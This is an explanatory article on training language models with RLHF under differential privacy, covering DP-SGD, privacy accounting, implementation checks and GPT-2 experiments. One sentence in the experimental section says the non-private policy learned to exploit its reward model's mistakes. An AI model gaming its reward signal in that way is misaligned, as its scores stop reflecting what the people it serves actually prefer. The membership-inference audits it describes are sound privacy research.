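# DP-RLHF: training language models on human feedback under differential privacy

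## How models learn from feedback, and what differential privacy promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they like better, and adjust the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. DP-RLHF adds differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much the trained model can reveal about any one record it learned from. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version that covers every stage of training.

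Wu and colleagues' slides for the machine learning conference ICLR open with an example of a design app. Two users type prompts, the app returns designs, and the users send feedback on them. The developer wants the app's model to learn from these interactions, but the slides label the material "Eyes-off private data!", meaning that nobody should look at it. Keeping staff away from the data is not enough, because training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, sometimes so much that the model will complete a private record for anyone who supplies the opening words. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes such memorisation of single examples even under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed.

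### The training stages and their data

RLHF starts from a model that has been pre-trained on a vast public corpus to continue text. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which each record holds an input and a reference answer, and the model learns to imitate the answer. For one of their tasks, summarisation, Wu and colleagues used Reddit posts, each paired with a short summary.

Reference answers are expensive to produce, and Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add that they may miss the finer judgements people make. So developers also collect comparisons. A record in this second stage consists of an input $x$, two answers $y_0$ and $y_1$, usually from the SFT model, and a bit $b$ (0 or 1) that marks the answer a person preferred. From many such records developers train a reward model $r$, which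 takes an input and an answer and returns a single score. Each record has a loss $\ell$, and training lowers the average of these losses:

$$\ell = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y_b)-r(x,y_{1-b})\big).$$

Here $y_b$ is the preferred answer and $y_{1-b}$ the rejected one. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns the gap between their scores into the model's estimate of the probability that a person would pick $y_b$. If the scores tie, that probability is 50% and the loss on the record is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the gap, so the scores have no natural zero.

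Some tasks don't need this stage. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a public sentiment classifier as the reward model to train a language model to write positive film reviews.

The last stage uses bare prompts, without answers or ratings. The model in training, now called the policy and written $\pi$, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates a response $y$ to each prompt $x$, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier. PPO moves in small steps: its objective gives no extra credit for pushing a response's probability up beyond a fixed band around the old value. The score that it maximises also contains a penalty:

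$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{LM^{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The fraction is the policy's probability of giving response $y$ after prompt $x$, divided by the SFT model's probability of doing so, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy makes a response twice as likely as it was under the SFT model, the penalty lowers the response's score by $0.69\beta$. The penalty keeps the policy close to a model that already writes competently and limits overfitting to a finite set of comparisons.

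Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or PPO. It scores an answer as $\beta$ times the log-ratio above and uses that score in the pairwise loss, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Prompts alone can reveal a lot about a person. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who describes an early-onset Parkinson's diagnosis and asks about changing medication. The prompt doesn't include a name, but the details together could identify the engineer.

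### The guarantee

Differential privacy compares what training would produce with a given record and without it. Write $M$ for the whole randomised training procedure, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ for two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S] + \delta.$$

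A result here is a full set of trained weights. Because $D_1$ and $D_2$ are interchangeable, the bound works in both directions, so one record can't make any result much more or much less likely. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ (delta) mean stronger privacy. If both were zero, the weights would not depend on the data at all, so the model would learn nothing from it.

Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the definition with an old survey technique. Each respondent to a survey about illegal drug use secretly flips a coin. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A drug user then answers yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, or about $e^{1.1}$, so the survey satisfies DP with an epsilon of about 1.1 and a delta of zero. Anyone who answered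 yes can say the coin determined their answer, but with a thousand answers the surveyor can subtract the expected random ones and estimate the true share of drug users quite well. Private training similarly uses noise that hides one record but largely averages out over many.

Differential privacy (DP) limits what the trained model reveals. It does not restrict who can read the raw prompts on a company's servers or establish whether users agreed to the training. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) treats access and consent as separate privacy principles. A developer who takes "eyes-off" literally therefore needs access controls as well as DP.

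### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Developers of neural networks mostly obtain the guarantee through DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch $B$ from the dataset, giving every record the same chance of entering it.
2. For each record $i$ in the batch, compute the gradient $g_i$, the direction in weight space along which the loss on that record rises fastest.
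3. Clip it: if $g_i$ is longer than a fixed bound $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
5. Move the weights a small distance against the result.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the step size,

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big),\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\bar g.$$

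Without clipping, an unusual record could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. After clipping, adding or removing one record shifts the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is proportional to $C$. Clipping also distorts the signal. With $C=1$, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 10 to a tenth of its length. Larger batches reduce the relative effect of the noise, because the noise stays the same size while the sum of gradients grows.

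A training run takes hundreds or thousands of such steps, so its total privacy loss depends on how the losses from single steps combine. If two DP computations use the same data, their losses add up, which is called sequential composition. Two runs at an epsilon of 4 then have a total epsilon of at most 8, though over many steps finer accounting methods give a much lower total than the sum. If the two runs use disjoint sets of records, the total is only the larger of the two losses, here 4, because each record takes part in one run. Wu and colleagues use this rule, called parallel composition, to keep the total privacy loss of their three stages the same as that of one.

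Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so anything computed from a DP result without going back to the data has the same guarantee. Once a model's weights satisfy DP, a developer can publish them or use them to generate text, and no analysis of them by an attacker can weaken the guarantee.

The remaining rule, amplification by subsampling, makes long training runs practical. When a step uses a random sample of the data, any given record was probably left out, and that uncertainty strengthens the privacy guarantee. For small epsilons, the step's epsilon shrinks roughly in proportion to the sampling rate. A computation with an epsilon of 1 has an epsilon of about 0.017 if it runs on a random 1% of the records. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a dataset of a million examples with batches of 5,000, $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$. One pass over the data gives an epsilon of 0.59,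 and a hundred passes give 4.62, only about eight times as much. The rule requires a fresh random draw at every step. Many developers instead shuffle the data once and work through it in order, but still report the stronger guarantee that random sampling would give. Ponomareva and colleagues call this practice common but inaccurate.

### Reading epsilon

Suppose an attacker knows every record in a dataset except one, and wants to find out whether that one was in it. Leaving delta aside, a look at the trained model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. From even odds, the attacker's confidence can reach $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and no more. The ceiling depends a good deal on the suspicion the attacker starts with:

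| Initial suspicion | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 23% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 36% | 96.8% |

On these figures, an epsilon of 1 gives real protection, but an epsilon of 8 guarantees very little. Ponomareva and colleagues still call any epsilon up to 10 reasonable for machine learning, provided the guarantee covers everything one user contributed. They call the guarantee "strong" only when epsilon is at most 1.

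The lenient reading relies on epsilon being a worst-case bound. It has to hold for the most exposed record and the most revealing weights that training might produce, against an attacker who knows everything else. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) shows how far this can be from ordinary cases. Suppose a survey has 3,790 possible answers, one for each emoji, and returns the true answer 75% of the time and a random other one otherwise. For a yes-or-no question, the same 75% rate gave an epsilon of 1.1. With emoji, epsilon is about 9.3, because any particular wrong answer is so rare. An observer who had already narrowed the answer down to two emoji, and then sees one of them returned, can be almost certain it is true, and the large epsilon accurately reflects that risk. But it greatly overstates the risk from an observer who starts with no idea of the answer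 and would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

Researchers use audits to measure the gap between the theoretical privacy bound and what happens in practice. They plant test records (canaries) in the training data and attack the finished model, for instance by checking whether a canary's probability rose more during fine-tuning than that of similar text left out. The audit in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda et al., 2025) could demonstrate an epsilon of only about 1 for a language model whose theoretical value was 4. The paper also reports an attack on a small model trained without privacy protection, which identified 49.6% of the canaries while wrongly flagging 1% of the unused ones. That is slightly less than the guarantee allows for a protected model, since an epsilon of 4 would permit an attacker to identify up to about 55% at the same false positive rate.

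An audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, and a better attack can raise it. *UniAud* (2025) cites audits of models with a theoretical epsilon of 4 that reached about 1.3 from outside and 2.2 with access to the model's internals. Attackers who see every intermediate update come close to the theoretical limit, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) points to evidence that leakage at the same epsilon can differ significantly with the training settings. The theoretical limit holds even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, which is a good reason to want a small epsilon even where current audits find little leakage.

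### Reading delta

Delta allows for results on which the $e^{\varepsilon}$ bound fails. Wu and colleagues set it to $1/|D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of records. In the worst case the definition allows, each record has a probability of delta of being fully exposed, so this choice gives an expected total of one exposed record. For example, a procedure that picked one record at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with this delta and an epsilon of zero. This is why the usual advice is to keep delta far below $1/|D|$. For 100,000 records, lowering delta from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$ reduces this worst-case expected number from one to 0.01.

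DP-SGD does not fail in that way. With Gaussian noise, the rare results that break the stated bound still satisfy a somewhat looser one, and no record is suddenly exposed. Wu and colleagues also note that their guarantees hold at a smaller delta if epsilon is slightly larger. Their choice of delta makes the reported epsilons slightly smaller than the customary delta would, but it does not change the models.

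## Training the three stages under differential privacy

Wu and colleagues start by splitting the private dataset $D$ into three parts that share no records. $D_1$ holds inputs with reference answers, $D_2$ holds comparisons and $D_3$ holds bare prompts. Each part is used in one stage, and every stage runs at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on $D_1$ with DP-SGD. This gives the SFT model.
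2. Copy the SFT model, add a linear layer that outputs a single score, and train this reward model on $D_2$ with DP-SGD and the pairwise loss.
3. Make another copy of the SFT model, the policy, and train it on the prompts in $D_3$ with DPPPO, a version of PPO that satisfies differential privacy.

The film-review task does not need its own reward model, so the first half of its data goes to SFT and the second half to DPPPO.

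Wu and colleagues use LoRA for all the training, which they acknowledge is not standard in alignment work. They chose it because hyperparameters are more stable with LoRA under private training, and because it takes less computation, especially with DP-SGD, which needs a separate gradient for every record. They also conjecture that LoRA may stop the policy from drifting far from the SFT model.

LoRA also shrinks the noise, because DP-SGD adds noise to every trained weight and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Wu and colleagues train rank-4 additions to the query and value matrices. For the smallest GPT-2, these have roughly 150,000 weights, compared with 124 million in the full model. At the same $\sigma$ and $C$, the noise vector is about 29 times shorter than in full fine-tuning, while each record's clipped gradient can still have length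 up to $C$.

### Why the whole procedure is private

Suppose only one record in the three datasets changes. If it is in $D_1$, DP-SGD limits its effect on the SFT weights, and the later stages depend on it only through those weights, so they are post-processing. If it is in $D_2$, the SFT model doesn't depend on it, private training limits its effect on the reward model, and the policy is post-processing of the reward model. If it is in $D_3$, only DPPPO uses it, and DPPPO is itself differentially private. So the three models together are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP whichever dataset the record is in, by the parallel composition rule applied to stages that build on each other. A developer could therefore publish the SFT model and the reward model as well as the policy.

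The argument fails for a person with a record in each of the three sets. At an epsilon of 4 per stage, simple addition then gives a total of 12. Better accounting gives less, and a formula for Gaussian noise shows roughly how much. If $k$ releases each add noise with multiplier $\sigma$, together they reveal as much as a single release with multiplier $s=\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, and

$$\delta = \Phi\Big(\frac{1}{2s}-s\varepsilon\Big)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{1}{2s}-s\varepsilon\Big),$$

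where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single release with an epsilon of 4 and a delta of $10^{-5}$ needs $s\approx1.08$. Three of them give $s\approx0.62$, and at the same delta the formula returns an epsilon of about 7.6. A long DP-SGD run behaves roughly like one such release, so 7.6 is a fair estimate for the three stages. To keep the person's total at 4, each stage would have to run at about 2.1.

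Wu and colleagues say their framework can handle this case with finer composition theorems, though the developer would also have to decide how to divide the privacy budget among the stages. They made the simpler assumption that each user contributes to at most one set because they aimed to show that private alignment is possible.

### Why the reward model must be private too

The second stage needs its own noise because the noise DPPPO adds in the third stage is only enough to hide a prompt. A prompt affects an update only if the random draw included it, and then it shifts the sum of gradients by at most $C$.

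A comparison in $D_2$ affects PPO through the reward model, which scores every response in every minibatch. With an ordinary reward model, every PPO gradient would therefore depend on all the comparisons. Amplification by subsampling would fail for $D_2$, because no random draw would ever leave a comparison out. The clipping bound would also fail, because one changed comparison could alter all 256 gradients in a minibatch by up to $2C$ each, while the noise is sized for a total shift of $C$.

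Training the reward model with differential privacy avoids the problem, because DPPPO can then use the model as if it were public. Wu and colleagues leave open whether some other method could work without differential privacy in the second stage.

### When PPO needs no noise

A stage needs DP only if it reads private records. DPPPO protects the prompts in $D_3$. If those prompts are public, a developer can run ordinary PPO on them with the private SFT and reward models. The resulting policy is post-processing of those models, so the guarantee for $D_1$ and $D_2$ doesn't change, and the last stage needs no gradient clipping, noise or privacy accounting. Cho and Sun rely on this and apply DP only to reward learning. However, a developer can't reuse prompts from the private comparisons in ordinary PPO, because the reward model's guarantee doesn't cover a second, unprotected use of them.

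*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) considers the opposite case, training on confidential problems whose answers a public program can check. There is no reward model to protect, but the policy receives the private problem as input every time it attempts a solution, so the noise has to go into the policy update. The paper's algorithm is a private version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that generates several responses to each prompt and compares them.

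Whether a company needs DPPPO depends on where its prompts come from. The design app in Wu and colleagues' slides would need it because the model would be trained on users' prompts.

### DPPPO step by step

One round of DPPPO goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts from $D_3$ and generate a response to each with the current policy.
2. Score the responses with the reward model.
3. Compute the probability of each response under the policy and under the frozen SFT model, and subtract the drift penalty from the score.
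4. Divide the batch into minibatches.
5. For each prompt in a minibatch, compute the gradient of the PPO loss and clip it to length $C$.
6. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise, and update the weights. Then go on to the next minibatch.

Steps 1 to 4 are ordinary PPO. The privacy comes from steps 5 and 6, which are DP-SGD applied to PPO's loss. For a response with advantage $A$, the main part of that loss is

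$$\ell=-\min\big\{\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A\big\}.$$

The advantage measures how much better the response did than expected. The value head, a small extra output of the model, learns to predict how well a response will do. The ratio $\rho$ is the response's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip function limits $\rho$ to PPO's band, here from $1-\kappa$ to $1+\kappa$.

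DPPPO needs the clipping in step 5 as well as PPO's own clipping, which limits the credit for changing a probability but doesn't limit the length of the gradient for a single prompt. Cho and Sun show that inside PPO's clipping band, the gradient of the ratio is $\rho\,\nabla\log\pi$, and $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$ has no upper limit because $\pi$ can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Wu and colleagues also changed how often PPO uses each batch. Generating responses is slow, so ordinary PPO passes over the same batch several times before it generates a new one. TRL, the software library they used, makes four passes by default, but DPPPO makes only one.

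The reason is again amplification by subsampling, which relies on a fresh random draw for every update. A prompt in the batch for the first pass is certain to be there for the other three. The privacy accounting could first compose the four passes over the batch and then apply the gain from subsampling, but this calculation is more complicated, and Wu and colleagues left it for later work.

They did test whether the single pass hurts. With the smallest GPT-2 at an epsilon of 4 on the film-review task, the mean rewards over three runs were:

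| Passes per batch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 2.74 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.64 |
| 95% interval (±) | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Extra passes brought no improvement, so this test gives no reason to complicate the privacy accounting. However, it covers only one small model on one easy task, and the interval for eight passes is too wide to show whether they do harm.

### The settings for film reviews

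The film reviews come from IMDb, whose training set has 25,000. Private training uses 12,500 for SFT and the other 12,500 for DPPPO, while the non-private comparison uses all 25,000 in both stages. Private SFT runs for 40 epochs (passes over the whole dataset) with batches of 512, or about 980 noisy updates. The two versions of PPO compare as follows:

| | DPPPO | Ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 12,500 | 25,000 |
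| Batch | 4,096 | 256 |
| Minibatch | 256 | 16 |
| Passes per batch | 1 | 4 |
| Epochs | 100 | 1 |
| Weight updates | about 4,900 | about 6,250 |
| Responses generated | 1.25 million | 25,000 |

Wu and colleagues chose the batch sizes to keep the number of updates similar. The larger minibatches also reduce the effect of the noise. However, DPPPO needs more computation. It uses each response only once and runs for 100 epochs, so it generates 50 times as many responses.

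The clipping norm $C$ is 1.0 throughout. Wu and colleagues choose the noise multiplier for each target epsilon with a numerical accountant by Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, which gives a tighter total than simpler composition rules. The choice of accountant can noticeably change the reported epsilon. For one of Zhao and colleagues' configurations, a numerical accountant gives 8.0, while the older Rényi method gives 9.8 for the same training.

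The summarisation task has far more data, with 100,000 posts for SFT, 179,000 comparisons and 200,000 prompts. The private reward model trains for 50 epochs with batches of 4,096, or about 2,200 updates. DPPPO runs for only one epoch, or about 780 updates at the same minibatch size, because computing power was limited. Wu and colleagues say the shorter training hurts the private models.

### Checking that an implementation keeps the guarantee

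The proof covers the algorithm as written, but code can differ from it without visibly affecting the trained model. The most likely difference is that the code shuffles the data while the privacy accounting is done for Poisson sampling, in which every record enters every batch independently with a fixed probability. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) trace this mismatch to the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD. They show that for one pass of 10,000 steps with $\sigma=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, Poisson sampling gives an epsilon below 1.96, while shuffling gives more than 10.99, almost the same as going through the data in a fixed order.

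Shuffling puts every record in exactly one batch per pass, and every batch has the same size. An attacker who knows the other records can therefore sometimes work out which batch held the unknown one. This can weaken privacy amplification, which depends on keeping that batch secret.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the gap persists over several epochs, even when the data is reshuffled for each one. In their tests on advertising data, using correct random sampling instead of shuffling barely affected model accuracy at the same noise level. At large epsilons, however, shuffling may need less noise than random sampling.

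Audits also find the extra leakage in trained models. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, attacked a small image classifier that had a stated epsilon of 1 but used shuffled batches. They measured an epsilon of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96, within the stated limit, with batches of 1,000. The gap between measured and stated epsilon was largest with small batches and powerful attackers. Some faulty forms of shuffling leak even more. Code that formed the batches first and then shuffled only their order had a measured epsilon of 1.0 against a stated 0.1.

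Anyone who reuses DPPPO should therefore check the data loader. Wu and colleagues' pseudocode for DP-SGD draws each batch at random, but their PPO loop takes batches from the dataset in order and splits them into minibatches. Even if the batch of 4,096 is drawn at random, its 16 minibatches are not independent samples, since a prompt in one of them can't be in the other 15. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by making a single update per randomly drawn batch.

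Random sampling makes the batch size vary. The code has to divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size, because the actual size depends on which records were drawn. It may also have to truncate batches that don't fit in memory. Removing a record from a truncated batch then lets another one in, so the sum can shift by two clipped gradients instead of one. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, solve both problems by adding a random number of empty records to each batch. In their tests, this weakened the privacy guarantee by less than 1% once the average number of empty records matched the standard deviation of the batch size. For an expected minibatch of 256 out of 12,500, that would mean adding about 16 empty records on average.

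A second group of errors comes from quantities that the code computes across a whole batch. PPO implementations often normalize advantages by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. One unusual prompt then changes the gradients of all the others before clipping, and the noise is no longer enough to hide its influence. An adaptive drift penalty has a similar effect, because raising $\beta$ whenever the policy has moved too far on the latest batch carries unprotected information about those prompts into every later update. A fixed $\beta$ avoids this. Wu and colleagues kept TRL's default values for the settings specific to PPO, so a developer who copies their recipe should check the installed version's defaults.

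GRPO normalizes rewards only among the responses to one prompt. Zhao and colleagues show that this is safe if the code combines the gradients of all those responses and clips the result once. If it clipped the gradients of eight responses separately, removing the prompt could shift the gradient sum by as much as $8C$.

Zhao and colleagues test their code for these errors, and their tests would work for DPPPO too:

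- Compute the gradient for one prompt, change all the rewards of another prompt, and compute the first gradient again. The two results must match bit for bit.
- Add a record with an absurdly large gradient ($10^{12}$ in their test) and confirm that the clipped sum moves by no more than $C$, apart from rounding error.
- Draw thousands of batches and check that each record appears at the expected rate, independently of the others.
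- Run the accountant on a configuration with a published epsilon and compare the results.

When a server generates responses to many prompts at once, rounding can make one prompt's response depend on the other prompts in the batch, and these tests don't catch that. Zhao and colleagues disclosed this gap in their system but did not measure its effect.

The last check is whether the stated epsilon covers tuning. Each trial run on private data reveals something, if only through the settings that the developer keeps. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate over a wide range, following standard practice in private fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues follow the same practice, and they describe its stated epsilon as covering only the reported run. If a developer did ten runs on the same records at an epsilon of 4 each and released all ten models, the total epsilon would be about 16 by the Gaussian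 formula above. Releasing only the best model can give a much lower total, but the developer needs a separate analysis to show it. Tuning on public data adds nothing to epsilon, and neither does using public data to choose among checkpoints of a private run.

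## What privacy cost in the experiments

Wu and colleagues tested private alignment on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in three sizes (124, 355 and 774 million weights). The scores are now dated, but the gap between private and ordinary training is still informative. It was small on one of their two tasks and large on the other.

### Positive film reviews

In the easier task, the model gets the opening words of a film review and has to continue it in a positive tone. The reward is the score from a public sentiment classifier, averaged over test reviews. In the ICLR 2024 version, GPT-2 Large reached 3.20 at an epsilon of 4, while the best non-private model of any size reached 3.45. The models scored around −0.3 before any fine-tuning. Private training at an epsilon of 4 achieved about 89% of the non-private gain over that starting score for the small model, 86% for the medium one and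 97% for the large one.

The 2023 preprint has somewhat different figures, which show how the reward changed with epsilon:

| Model | Before training | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.30 | 2.28 | 2.81 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.09 |
| Medium | −0.28 | 2.75 | 2.85 | 3.07 | 3.01 | 3.47 |
| Large | −0.24 | 0.83 | 2.27 | 3.37 | 3.37 | 3.32 |

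With these numbers, the three shares would be 97%, 89% and 101%, so the revision alone moved them by 3 to 8 points. The small model also averaged 2.74 over the three runs that tested a single pass per batch at epsilon 4, compared with 3.00 in this table. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

The large model's collapse at an epsilon of 1 may come from poor settings. Wu and colleagues tuned only at an epsilon of 4 and reused those settings at other values, so the table may overstate how much strong privacy lowers scores. The large model's 97% understates the effect of privacy, because they never found settings that made the non-private large model beat the medium one. Private GPT-2 Large kept about 93% of the gain when compared with the best non-private score, 3.45.

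The runs also differed in ways other than noise. The private models were trained on half as many reviews in each stage, which hurts them, but generated 50 times as many responses during PPO, which probably helps. The classifier also rewards cheerful text whether or not it makes sense. Given the opening "I am not a fan of Sean Penn", private GPT-2 Large continued with a heart and "this film is great and worth watching!" The non-private version expressed love for the actor's "work in baseball". Wu and colleagues saw no difference in quality between private and non-private completions, but the non-private completions were already poor, so there was little room for privacy to make them worse.

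### Summaries that people prefer

The Reddit task uses all three stages, so it is the real test of private RLHF. The fair comparison is between each aligned model and the SFT model it started from, at the same epsilon. The table gives the mean reward before and after PPO:

| Model | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.44 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 1.53 |
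| Medium | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 1.76 |
| Large | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 1.14 | 0.52 → 1.06 | 0.51 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 1.49 |

At an epsilon of 4, private alignment raised the three models' rewards by 0.18, 0.27 and 0.54, compared with 0.90, 1.06 and 0.95 without privacy. These gains were 20%, 25% and 57% of the non-private ones. At an epsilon of 1, all three models got worse.

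The sigmoid formula for comparisons converts these score differences into probabilities. If one summary scores 0.54 higher than another, the estimated chance that a person will prefer it is 63%, and at a difference of 0.95 it is 72%. For the small model's gains, the chances are 54% with privacy and 71% without.

Privacy did little harm to the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At an epsilon of 4, the private SFT models scored between 0.02 and 0.13 below the non-private ones. Nearly all the loss came from the stages RLHF adds to SFT, which are training the reward model and optimizing the policy against it. The experiment can't show whether the noisy reward model or the noisy policy updates caused more of that loss.

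Some of the loss is probably avoidable. DPPPO ran for only one epoch, and the settings again came from tuning at an epsilon of 4. The large model did better at an epsilon of 2 than at 4 or 8, even though a lower epsilon requires more noise. Wu and colleagues attributed this to limited tuning and expected longer training and bigger models to narrow the gap.

The choice of judge also favours the non-private models. Wu and colleagues scored every summary with the non-private reward model because they expected it to be more accurate than the private one. But the non-private policy had trained on that same reward model and had learned to exploit its mistakes. The private policy had trained on a noisier reward model, which made different mistakes. The true gap in quality could therefore be smaller than the table suggests. Only human raters could settle this, but the human comparisons came from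 an existing OpenAI dataset, and nobody rated the summaries written by the models in the experiment.

ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, isn't very useful for judging the effect of privacy. Wu and colleagues report that it falls during alignment, which would make sense if the raters' taste differs from that of the people who wrote the references. But for the private medium model, it rises slightly at every epsilon.

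They also ran no privacy attack on either task. The experiments measure what the guarantee cost, but not how much leakage it prevented.

### Making only the reward model private

Cho and Sun propose dropping private policy training. A developer trains a private reward model on all the comparisons, has a public model write $N$ answers to each new prompt, and returns the one with the highest reward. The steps after reward model training add no privacy loss because they only post-process the private reward model.

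Their main argument concerns clipping. Policy gradients can be arbitrarily long, so DP-SGD has to clip many of them, and their average can then point in the wrong direction. A simple reward model avoids this. Freeze the language model, take its internal representation $\phi(x,y)$ of a prompt and answer, and train only a weight vector $\theta$, so that $r(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\theta\rangle$. The gradient for one comparison is then

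$$\nabla\ell = -\alpha\,\big(\phi(x,y_b)-\phi(x,y_{1-b})\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

If every representation has length at most $L$, every gradient has length at most $2L$. A clipping bound of $2L$ then leaves every gradient unchanged, so the only distortion is the noise, which averages to zero.

Cho and Sun then bound the loss in quality. Let $\Delta$ be the shortfall of the resulting policy from the best possible one, where the value of a policy is its true reward minus $1/\eta$ times its drift from the public model. (The parameter $\eta$ is $1/\beta$ in the earlier notation, so a small $\eta$ keeps the policy close.) With $n$ comparisons and $d$ trained weights, and with high probability,

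$$\Delta \le \tilde O\left(\eta d\left[\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{(n\varepsilon)^2}\right]\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary error from finite data, and the second is the extra error that privacy adds, which shrinks faster as data accumulates. They also prove that no private method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors once $n$ is well above $d/\varepsilon$.

It is tempting to read a sample size off this formula. The privacy term drops below the ordinary one when $n$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$, which at an epsilon of 1 is a single comparison. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides the reason this can't be right. In the proof, the privacy term carries an extra factor of $L^2/\mu^2$, where

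$$\mu=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,s(1-s),\qquad s=\operatorname{sigmoid}(2RL).$$

Here $R$ limits the length of $\theta$, and $\lambda$ measures how much the two answers in a pair differ along the direction in which they differ least. Because the variation is spread over $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is at most $4L^2/d$. For $L=R=1$ and the 2,048 features in the language model experiment, $\mu$ is at most about 0.0001, and the hidden factor is at least 95 million. The theorem also requires $n\ge(32L^2/\lambda)\log(d/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the allowed probability of failure. For $\rho=0.05$, that means at least 174,000 comparisons, but the experiment used 32,000. The bound describes how the error scales, but developers can't use it to decide how much data to collect.

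### How well the simpler design works

The first test is a small synthetic problem with seven features, where the true reward is known. Cho and Sun compare their method with DP-DPO, which runs DPO with DP-SGD, and with a two-stage baseline they call DP-RLHF. At $\eta=0.5$, an epsilon of 1 and 1,000 comparisons, the average shortfall was 0.024 for their method, 0.059 for DP-RLHF and 0.270 for DP-DPO. The most that any policy could gain over the reference model was about 0.056, so on average both baselines left the model worse than it had been. The table shows how often that happened, out of 30 runs per setting:

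| $\eta$ | Comparisons | Private reward model only | DP-RLHF | DP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 7% | 47% | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 2 | 100 | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The new method's advantage is clearest at $\eta=0.5$, where the value function penalizes drift most heavily, including the random drift that noise causes. At $\eta=1$ and 1,000 comparisons, DP-DPO ties with the new method. With only 100 comparisons, every method often does harm, and at $\eta=2$ DP-DPO is by far the safest.

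The baselines could also have been stronger. They used a clipping bound of $2L$, but Cho and Sun found that at $\eta=0.5$ both baselines got worse as the bound grew from $L$ to $4L$, so using $L$, the smallest bound they tried, would have narrowed the gap. DP-RLHF also differs from DPPPO, Wu and colleagues' algorithm. It adjusts the policy on fixed pairs of answers, with the reward difference in place of an advantage, and it generates no responses and has no value head. Its results are therefore only weak evidence of how DPPPO would perform.

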